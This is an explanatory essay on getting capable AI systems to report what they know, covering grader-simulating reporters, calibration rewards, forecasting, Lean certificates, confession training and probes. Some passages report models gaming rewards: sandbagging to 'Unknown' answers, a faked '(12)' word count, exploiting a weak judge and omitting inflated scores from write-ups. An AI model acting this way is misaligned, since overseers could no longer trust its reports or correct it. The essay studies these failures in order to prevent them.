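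The same formula suggests that this protection weakens as students become more capable. A student that can represent everything has $A = 0$, but it filters out none of the supervisor's errors, so its error equals the supervisor's. Theorem 5.1 describes that extreme. Li and Cai's result is reassuring for a student with limited abilities, but less so for a superhuman one that can learn exactly when its graders make mistakes.

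### Flawless grading can still fail

In Theorem 5.2, the grader never makes a mistake during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues' code reviewer shows how this can go wrong. An engineer grades verdicts on programs simple enough to judge without error, and the system later reviews programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The programs in this table are invented:

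| Program | Truth | Engineer | Honest reviewer | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: adds up a list of numbers | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Training: should find the smallest number but returns the largest | buggy | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| Later: searches a sorted list but fails if the list is extremely long | buggy | correct | buggy | correct |
| Later: uses an unfamiliar trick that looks wrong but works | correct | buggy | correct | buggy |

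The two reviewers earn the same reward on the training programs, and they would still do so if we added a million more programs of the same kind. They disagree on the later programs, where the simulator approves a hidden fault and rejects good code. The simulator is no less able than before and may represent the fault perfectly well, but it has learned a different goal that happened to require the same answers during training.

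The proof follows the same reasoning. "Give the true verdict" and "give the engineer's verdict" have the same best policies in training, so a system that always gives the engineer's verdict also earns the maximum reward in training. If the training method may produce any system that earns the maximum, it may produce this one.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between capable systems, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either of two such systems. This assumption contains much of the conclusion. If training might produce any capable system, and an evaluation simulator is a capable system, then training might produce an evaluation simulator. The proof adds that perfect grading doesn't rule the simulator out, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one.

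The paper's abstract goes further and concludes that no training strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system. But when two systems get identical rewards, the training algorithm can still reach one much more easily than the other, for example because it is simpler. If someone could prove that the algorithm always reaches the honest system, they could be certain of honesty without looking inside the network, despite the theorem.

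The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A real system might represent particles, or something less familiar, and have no variable for "the diamond is in the room". It would then be unclear what would count as an honest answer about the diamond. But this assumption makes the developers' task easier, so dropping it would not help them.

Grading only behaviour is a more important restriction, because the two reporters work differently internally. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator can get its answer from an earlier stage of the computation. Developers who could use this difference in training would have a reason to prefer one reporter even when both give the same answers.

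### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the translator. They tested each idea in a game where one side proposed a training method and the other tried to describe a case in which it would fail. One plausible case, however unlikely, was enough to reject a method, because they wanted a method that would work for any future system.

One idea is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others would believe the video, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly and loses reward. However, a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses answers correctly, and still fails when the system exploits physics that no person knows.

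AI assistants could help people learn that physics. But training a network to make good predictions may take much less computing than finding an explanation people can understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest, for example, that training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computing than training a more powerful AlphaFold.

Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. If that model takes 10 million parameters and translation takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. But a larger predictor may be harder to translate, and if translation takes 50 million parameters, the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already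 made. They could neither show nor rule out that this would work with the right training data.

### Does training favour honest answers?

A critic can reply that rewarding true answers might still produce an honest system. Training always favours some solutions over others, and a capable system has already worked out what is true, so reporting it might be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues also find this plausible at first sight. If the critic is right, training on easy questions should produce correct answers to hard ones.

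*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that models trained only on the easier versions of a set of tasks improved on the harder versions with every training method except plain fine-tuning on examples. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found more limited gains in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used results from thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, they sometimes did worse than before training.

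Neither result settles the argument with the critic. Kordi and colleagues measured what is hard for models and found that it has little to do with what is hard for people. The gap that matters for honesty is between what graders can check and what the system can work out, and a question that graders have no hope of checking can be easy for the system. We also can't tell which policy a model has learned from its accuracy on hard questions if an expert grader would have given the same answers. A useful test needs questions where the true answer differs from the one the grader would give.

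In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built such cases by training models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for instance, models given Bob's name treated a sum as right if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' activations on easy Alice questions, because the correct answer and the model's output are the same there but differ on hard Bob questions.

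The probes mostly followed the correct answer. In predicting the truth on hard questions, probes fitted to Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.87 for probes fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap between these scores, although it had seen only easy Alice questions. This is good evidence that the simpler solution can be the truthful one. But the models had learned to answer hard questions correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so the truth was close to something they said. A superhuman system might never have been rewarded for stating the truth about hard cases.

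Other tests had worse results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes fitted to simple number comparisons, along with methods that use no correct labels. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. These methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model, which often isn't truth.

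Probes may transfer better between tasks in larger models. The probe fitted to number comparisons distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 in one with 8 billion. A single comparison between two models is weak evidence of a trend.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, show that a single model can switch between judging what is true and judging what sounds true as it trains. They gave language models examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled correctly, so that "is true" and "sounds true" fitted the labels equally well. They then asked about surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and about common misconceptions. They repeated this test on copies of the models saved at different points in training.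 The models switched repeatedly, even though their scores on ordinary tests stayed steady.

The size of such switches is clearest in an arithmetic test where the answers to the examples happened to be 1, 2 and 3. A model could either do the next sum or continue the pattern with 4. One model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly 81 percent of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Larger models followed the false patterns less often, but switched in the same way on harder tasks.

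Wen and colleagues put the examples in the prompt, so they didn't train a reporter as ARC imagined. Their results still count against the idea that capable models naturally settle on the truth when the examples also fit other policies. The critic is right that training makes some policies more likely than others, but which ones can depend on the task, the model and even the latest batch of data. To find out which policy a model has learned, developers would have to test it on questions that they can answer but the graders of the training data could not.

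### Where outcomes do the grading

Game engines largely avoid this problem. AlphaZero's value estimate is graded against the result of the game, so an evaluation simulator would predict that result, as an honest estimator would. Theorem 5.2 requires a grader that is wrong somewhere outside training, but here the grade is the result itself, which can't be wrong. KataGo's 99 percent win estimates in games it was losing were failures of competence, because no grader had rewarded it for rating those positions as safe.

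AlphaFold's confidence score is in a similar position when it is used to estimate how well a prediction will match a measured structure. But the database can be wrong about a protein's shape in the cell, as it was for 4E-BP2, in the same way that the engineer was wrong about subtle faults.

Suppose developers add a text output to a Go engine and train it to answer players' questions. They can usually grade answers to "Is this group of stones safe?" by letting strong engines play on. Playing on doesn't produce a result to compare with an answer to "Why does this move work?", so a strong player has to grade it. In positions the player understands, the text output can earn the same reward whether it gives the engine's real reasons or predicts which reasons the player will accept. When the engine plays a move for a reason no human has thought of, an output that predicts what the player will accept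 still gives a familiar reason, and the player is likely to approve it.

Experiments on the board can settle part of such a question. In the chess puzzle with the bishop, for example, we can test the claim that a pawn matters in that position by putting it back and running the engine again. This doesn't test a claim about the general idea behind the move.

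## Can a system be trained to state its uncertainty truthfully?

A stated probability is easier to grade than an explanation. If a model attaches "70 percent" to many of its answers, developers can count how many of those answers are right, without judging whether the number sounds convincing. AlphaFold's pLDDT shows that training against measurements can produce an accurate confidence score. Language models can also state a confidence with each answer, but the usual outcome training does not reward them for getting it right.

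### What a reward for correct answers ignores

Let $o$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The usual reward is $R = o$, which does not depend on $q$. A model whose answer has a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.7 on average whether it states a confidence of 10 percent or 100 percent. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower.

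In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

After training for correctness alone, the model answered 63.0 percent of the test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.37. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence and weighted by size. A model that always claimed 100 percent confidence and was right 63 percent of the time would have an error of 0.37. This model nearly did that, stating confidence above 90 percent for almost every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at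 separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50).

### Scores that favour the true probability

AlphaFold's confidence head learns from a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The best-known rule of this kind is the Brier score, $(q-o)^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-o)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

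$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$, so stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If developers penalised the distance $|q-o|$ without squaring it, the expected penalty for $p = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4q$. This is lowest at $q = 1$, so the model would learn to claim certainty about any answer that was more likely right than wrong.

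The same calculation works with a system's own probability in place of the true one. If a system gives its answer a 70 percent chance of being right, its expected penalty is lowest when it states 70 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes proper scoring rules as an incentive to state one's true belief. These rules cover the case that Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty leaves aside, where a system reports how likely its best guess is to be right, along with the guess.

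### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

The Brier score is a bad reward by itself. A model that has a 70 percent chance of answering correctly, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.21, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no penalty. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero.

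Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), therefore adds the score to the reward for correctness:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, it earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance. An answer with a 20 percent chance could earn at most 0.04 on average.

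This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which trains AlphaFold's confidence head, is proper too, but its penalty for a right answer, $-\ln q$, grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest confidence earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, so the model scores higher by not trying to answer correctly.

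Damani and colleagues work out when this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus $\lambda$, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating $p$ when the answer turns out right and wrong. Better answers always earn more if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } p.$$

When an answer is right instead of wrong, the model gains a bonus of $\lambda$, but its penalty also changes. The bonus must be at least as large as any increase in the penalty. For the Brier score, the change in penalty is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which has no upper limit, so no bonus is large enough for every $p$.

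A guessing game confirmed this. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and unknown odds, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4 percent of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time.

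### Results inside and outside the training domain

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error at a cost of about one percentage point of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tested the models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
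|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone worsened calibration on the other questions, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

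An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's stated confidences on those questions were also inconsistent. When a question has only one right answer, the model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100 percent. They added up to about 100 percent on HotpotQA but to more on the unfamiliar questions, so at least some of the confidences there were too high.

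### Training the confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the two parts of the reward. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident attempts are right more often than its less confident ones. The reward for correctness makes the confident attempts more common, which raises the average confidence, while the calibration score pushes it down. Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible model would satisfy both parts, but the two can still conflict during training.

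Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the words in the first part, and a second reward adjusts only the confidence. These are the averages over five sets of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
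| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The correctness-only model reached 60.4 percent when Ma and colleagues read its confidence from its word probabilities instead of asking for a number, so DCPO preserved accuracy but did not improve it. The bottom row is good evidence that the separation itself helped. But Damani and colleagues had tried something similar on HotpotQA. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. The resulting model had an accuracy of 62.0 percent and a calibration error of 0.08, which was no better than RLCR.

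In theory, DCPO's confidence reward can also favor overconfidence. The model answers each question eight times, and the target for its confidence in each answer is a mixture of the group's accuracy and whether that answer was right. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target. Suppose five of the eight answers are right and the two parts of the mixture have equal weight. The target is then about 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right should state a confidence of 0.625, for an expected penalty of 0.23. If it states 0.81, the expected penalty is only 0.19. Calibration was still good in these tests, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

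### Confidence rewards that models exploit

Damani and colleagues saw models give up on purpose in the guessing game, but not when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found it on ordinary questions too. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with different confidence scores added to the reward for correctness. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was:

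| Confidence score added | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier score changes the expected reward for an honest attempt to $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. An answer with a 40 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model does better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, as it sometimes did. Its accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with this explanation. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled Brier score and the logarithmic score reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model trained only for correctness solved 53 percent of the easiest problems.

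These answers look modest and are perfectly calibrated, but they hide what the model could have worked out. Bottman and Oblomkov's model similarly learned to say "I don't know" because its training penalized wrong answers too heavily.

The doubled Brier score is bounded, so a bounded penalty is not enough to prevent this. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper score does prevent it if, at a stated confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. At zero confidence, both earn 0 with RLCR's reward, but with the doubled Brier score a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The penalty for confident mistakes can even be unlimited, as in one of their safe rewards, which gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

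The choice among safe rewards still affects which mistakes remain after imperfect training. Models trained with rewards that lightly penalise overconfidence tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the Brier score.

### When events settle the probability

Forecasting doesn't need the answer key used in these experiments, because the event eventually shows whether a prediction was right. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The reward was minus the Brier score. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before the forecast date.

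They tested it on 1,265 later questions. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model more accurate than a much larger one, though it remained well behind the people who bet on the site.

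The training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper score. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, a step that Bottman and Oblomkov left out. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and a group contains one forecast of 0.9 and one of 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the honest forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size. The forecast of 1 then gains nine times out of ten and loses the same amount the other time, so GRPO pushes the model towards certainty. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9 percent without the division.

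Later projects have extended the method. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on questions generated from daily news. The model matched OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at forecasting and also made fewer false statements on a test of general knowledge. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't leak into the model's information. That model's forecasts generally improved over eight days of training.

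The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), Mantic's guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines, reports scores on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The model had the same background research before and after training, so the research can't explain the gain.

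### How the forecasts compare with the best people

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

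The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, fairly objects that old predictions are no substitute for live competition. However, a live contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places.

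AI systems therefore forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind, but outcome training explains only part of their performance. The leading system on ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic succeeded in earlier tournaments using general-purpose models without extra training on forecasts. As with pLDDT, though, human ability doesn't limit how far outcome training can improve the forecasts.

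### What a calibrated probability leaves out

A calibrated system can still withhold most of its information. Suppose a system can correctly sort a set of events into two equal groups, one in which each event has a 90 percent chance of happening and one in which each has a 10 percent chance. If it states 50 percent for every event, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. Stating 90 percent for the first group and 10 percent for the second would keep the calibration perfect and lower the score to 0.09.

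Training on the Brier score rewards more informative forecasts, so the danger is in using calibration alone to test honesty. The Brier score is a better test, but people can recognize 0.25 as a poor score only if they know that 0.09 was possible. If no person can forecast the events better than the system's stated forecasts, nobody may notice that the system is withholding information.

This also makes some of the results less impressive. RLCR's model answered 62.1 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly. If it had stated 62.1 percent confidence every time, it would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. Its actual Brier score was 0.21, so its confidences helped only modestly to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Mantic's test, always answering 18.8 percent, the share of similar events that had happened in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3 points,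 about half the trained model's score.

Scoring a forecast also requires a known outcome. Some of the market questions in ForecastBench won't resolve until 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system. Other questions never resolve, such as how an election victory for the Democrats would affect the chance of a stock market crash, an example from Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). After the election, we can see whether a crash follows, but not whether one would have followed the other result. On such questions, we can't use scores to distinguish a system that reports its own probability from one that reports whatever its users find plausible.

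When answers are marked against a key, a model's stated confidence is an estimate of whether its answer will match the key. In training, Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers right only if they matched the key word for word. A model that gave a true answer in unusual wording would therefore score higher by stating low confidence in it. When a model can predict such marking errors, the score rewards it for behaving like an evaluation simulator.

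Finally, a probability comes without reasons, and grading it doesn't make any accompanying reasons accurate. Models trained with RLCR wrote an analysis of their uncertainty, but on mathematics it was often generic and didn't mention particular steps of the solution. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used a second language model to check example forecasts for invented facts and for claims that contradicted the evidence, and trained only on the forecasts that passed. This can remove false reasons, but the remaining statements may be true without having influenced the forecast.

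Mantic's model comes closer to giving reasons, because it builds its forecast from scenarios, each with a weight and a range of likely dates. Suppose it gives a ceasefire by June a 30 percent chance, mostly from a scenario in which an election brings in a new government. Another version of the model also gives 30 percent, but mostly from a scenario in which the army runs out of ammunition. The two versions get the same reward as each other, whether or not a ceasefire happens by June and whatever the reason.

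## What else could make a capable system report what it knows?

A scoring rule can make a system report its probabilities honestly when the answers eventually become known, but it can't grade questions that never resolve or the reasons behind a forecast. Developers can also require the system to give evidence that a program can check, or reward it separately for admitting what it did. Researchers can try to read the answer from a network's activations. A more ambitious proposal is to build a system whose only task is to estimate what is true.

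### Proofs that a computer can check

People who can check every step of a proof don't need to trust its author. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it will reject any proof a dishonest system offers for a false statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, along with Lean proofs of some of the results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. By itself, this is weak evidence that checking in Lean prevents such errors, since three papers chosen at random would all lack code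 about one time in six. But Lean should catch a sign error, because the steps that depend on it would no longer follow.

The checker confirms only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. No proof of that version would pass, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the formal version required $a$ to be strictly between 0 and 1, no whole number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and the checker would accept a very short proof.

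Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove the conjecture. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers also state that infinitely many exist. Someone who hears only that Lean checked the proof could easily think it had checked this second claim too.

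Comparing the two statements can be hard. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since wrong definitions might well have made it false.

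Running the checker can be difficult too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same author's computer ran out of memory checking it. The check succeeded on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers would have to trust someone else's report that the proof passed.

Lean also doesn't check the prose in a paper, including any explanation of which idea made the proof work. QUEEN's training had the same gap, since Stockfish checked the moves in QUEEN's commentary but not the reasons. A certificate also covers only what a system chooses to submit. If a system found a counterexample to a popular conjecture and kept it secret, all its published proofs would still pass.

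### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Most questions have no formal proof. For these, developers could ask a capable model for a written solution and reward it only if a weaker model, the checker, accepts the solution. To earn the reward, the capable model would have to break its reasoning into steps that the checker can follow, which should also make the reasoning easier for people to follow.

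This works only if a correct solution is the easiest way to convince the checker. Suppose an accepted solution earns 1 point, and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones that the model has polished to look convincing. On a hard problem, the model finds a correct solution in a quarter of its attempts and otherwise admits failure, which earns nothing. Honest attempts earn 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 points on average, less than the 0.3 the model could earn by polishing a wrong solution every time. If the checker accepted only 10 percent of the polished solutions, honest attempts would earn more. Bottman and Oblomkov's models also had to choose between gambling on real evidence and bluffing, but here the reward for bluffing depends on how easily the checker is fooled.

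Developers could train a second model to write convincing wrong solutions and teach the checker to reject them. The checker might still accept new kinds of wrong solutions, just as the Go engine KataGo learned to handle the attacks it had met but still lost to new ones. Rewarding the main model for convincing the checker also discourages it from using correct arguments the checker can't follow, so it may become easier to verify while reporting less of what it knows.

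### Rewarding a confession separately

Epoch's research models knew that their repeated runs inflated their scores, but their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to ask for such information. After a model answers, it is prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

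A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty and completeness. Its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, and nothing the answering model admits can lower that reward. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak and three colleagues, who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds of the crime.

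Suppose a model can earn 1 for its answer by cheating on a test, or 0.6 by trying honestly, and an accurate confession earns another 1:

| What the model does | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats and denies it, and the judge notices | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and says so | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

When a model's confession is rewarded separately from its answer, the model earns the most by cheating and admitting it. If an admission cancelled the reward for the answer, cheating and admitting it would earn no more than cheating and denying it, so the model would have no reason to prefer the admission. Separating the rewards gives the model a reason to be honest about cheating, but it still rewards the cheating. OpenAI therefore describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

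In one example, a user asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after its first sentence, which has 11 words, apparently to convince whoever graded the letter. In its confession, the model said that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. That would be about 9 percent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

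The 4.4 percent also excludes false admissions, where a model that followed its instructions confesses to breaking them. A model that confessed to everything would get the best possible score on this measure, 0 percent, even though its confessions would give developers no information. OpenAI says the confessions are usually accurate and that most errors come from honest confusion, but its announcement gives no overall rate of false admissions.

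### What happens when the judge is weak

The judge of a confession could also be wrong, and a model could learn to confess to whatever the judge expects. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the weak judge rated the answers higher while a stronger judge rated them lower, so the model had learned to exploit its grader. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

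OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a coherent story that will satisfy the judge. Another reason may be that a confession can be easier to check than a claim of success. If the model confesses that the letter's first sentence is too short, even a weak judge knows where to look and can count the words. A claim that the model followed every instruction is harder to confirm, as is a claim that a program is correct.

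This makes the result less reassuring for superhuman systems. Suppose a system designs a bridge and knows of a weakness that no engineer would recognise even after reading about it. The judge couldn't verify an admission, while "fully complied" would look accurate. The judge would be like the engineer who graded code with hidden faults, and the reward could favour a system that confesses only to what the judge would find. OpenAI's experiment used failures that a stronger model could recognise, so it doesn't test this case. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept, since it used little data and computation.

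Confessions still help with a common and important kind of failure, where a model takes a shortcut that people would understand immediately if told about it. Epoch's repeated training runs were one such shortcut.

### Finding the right layer

Researchers can use a probe to look for an answer that a system knows but doesn't give. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when Bob's name appeared in the prompt, but the models still carried nearly all the information about the correct answer. A probe trained with the correct labels for Bob's hard questions reached an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice's. Finding that information without those labels is harder, and the best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79.

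The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer even when the model was about to give Bob's, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This fits a network that works out the correct answer before it produces its output. Other systems may not have such a middle layer, but developers can look for one by checking where a probe's predictions stop matching the system's output.

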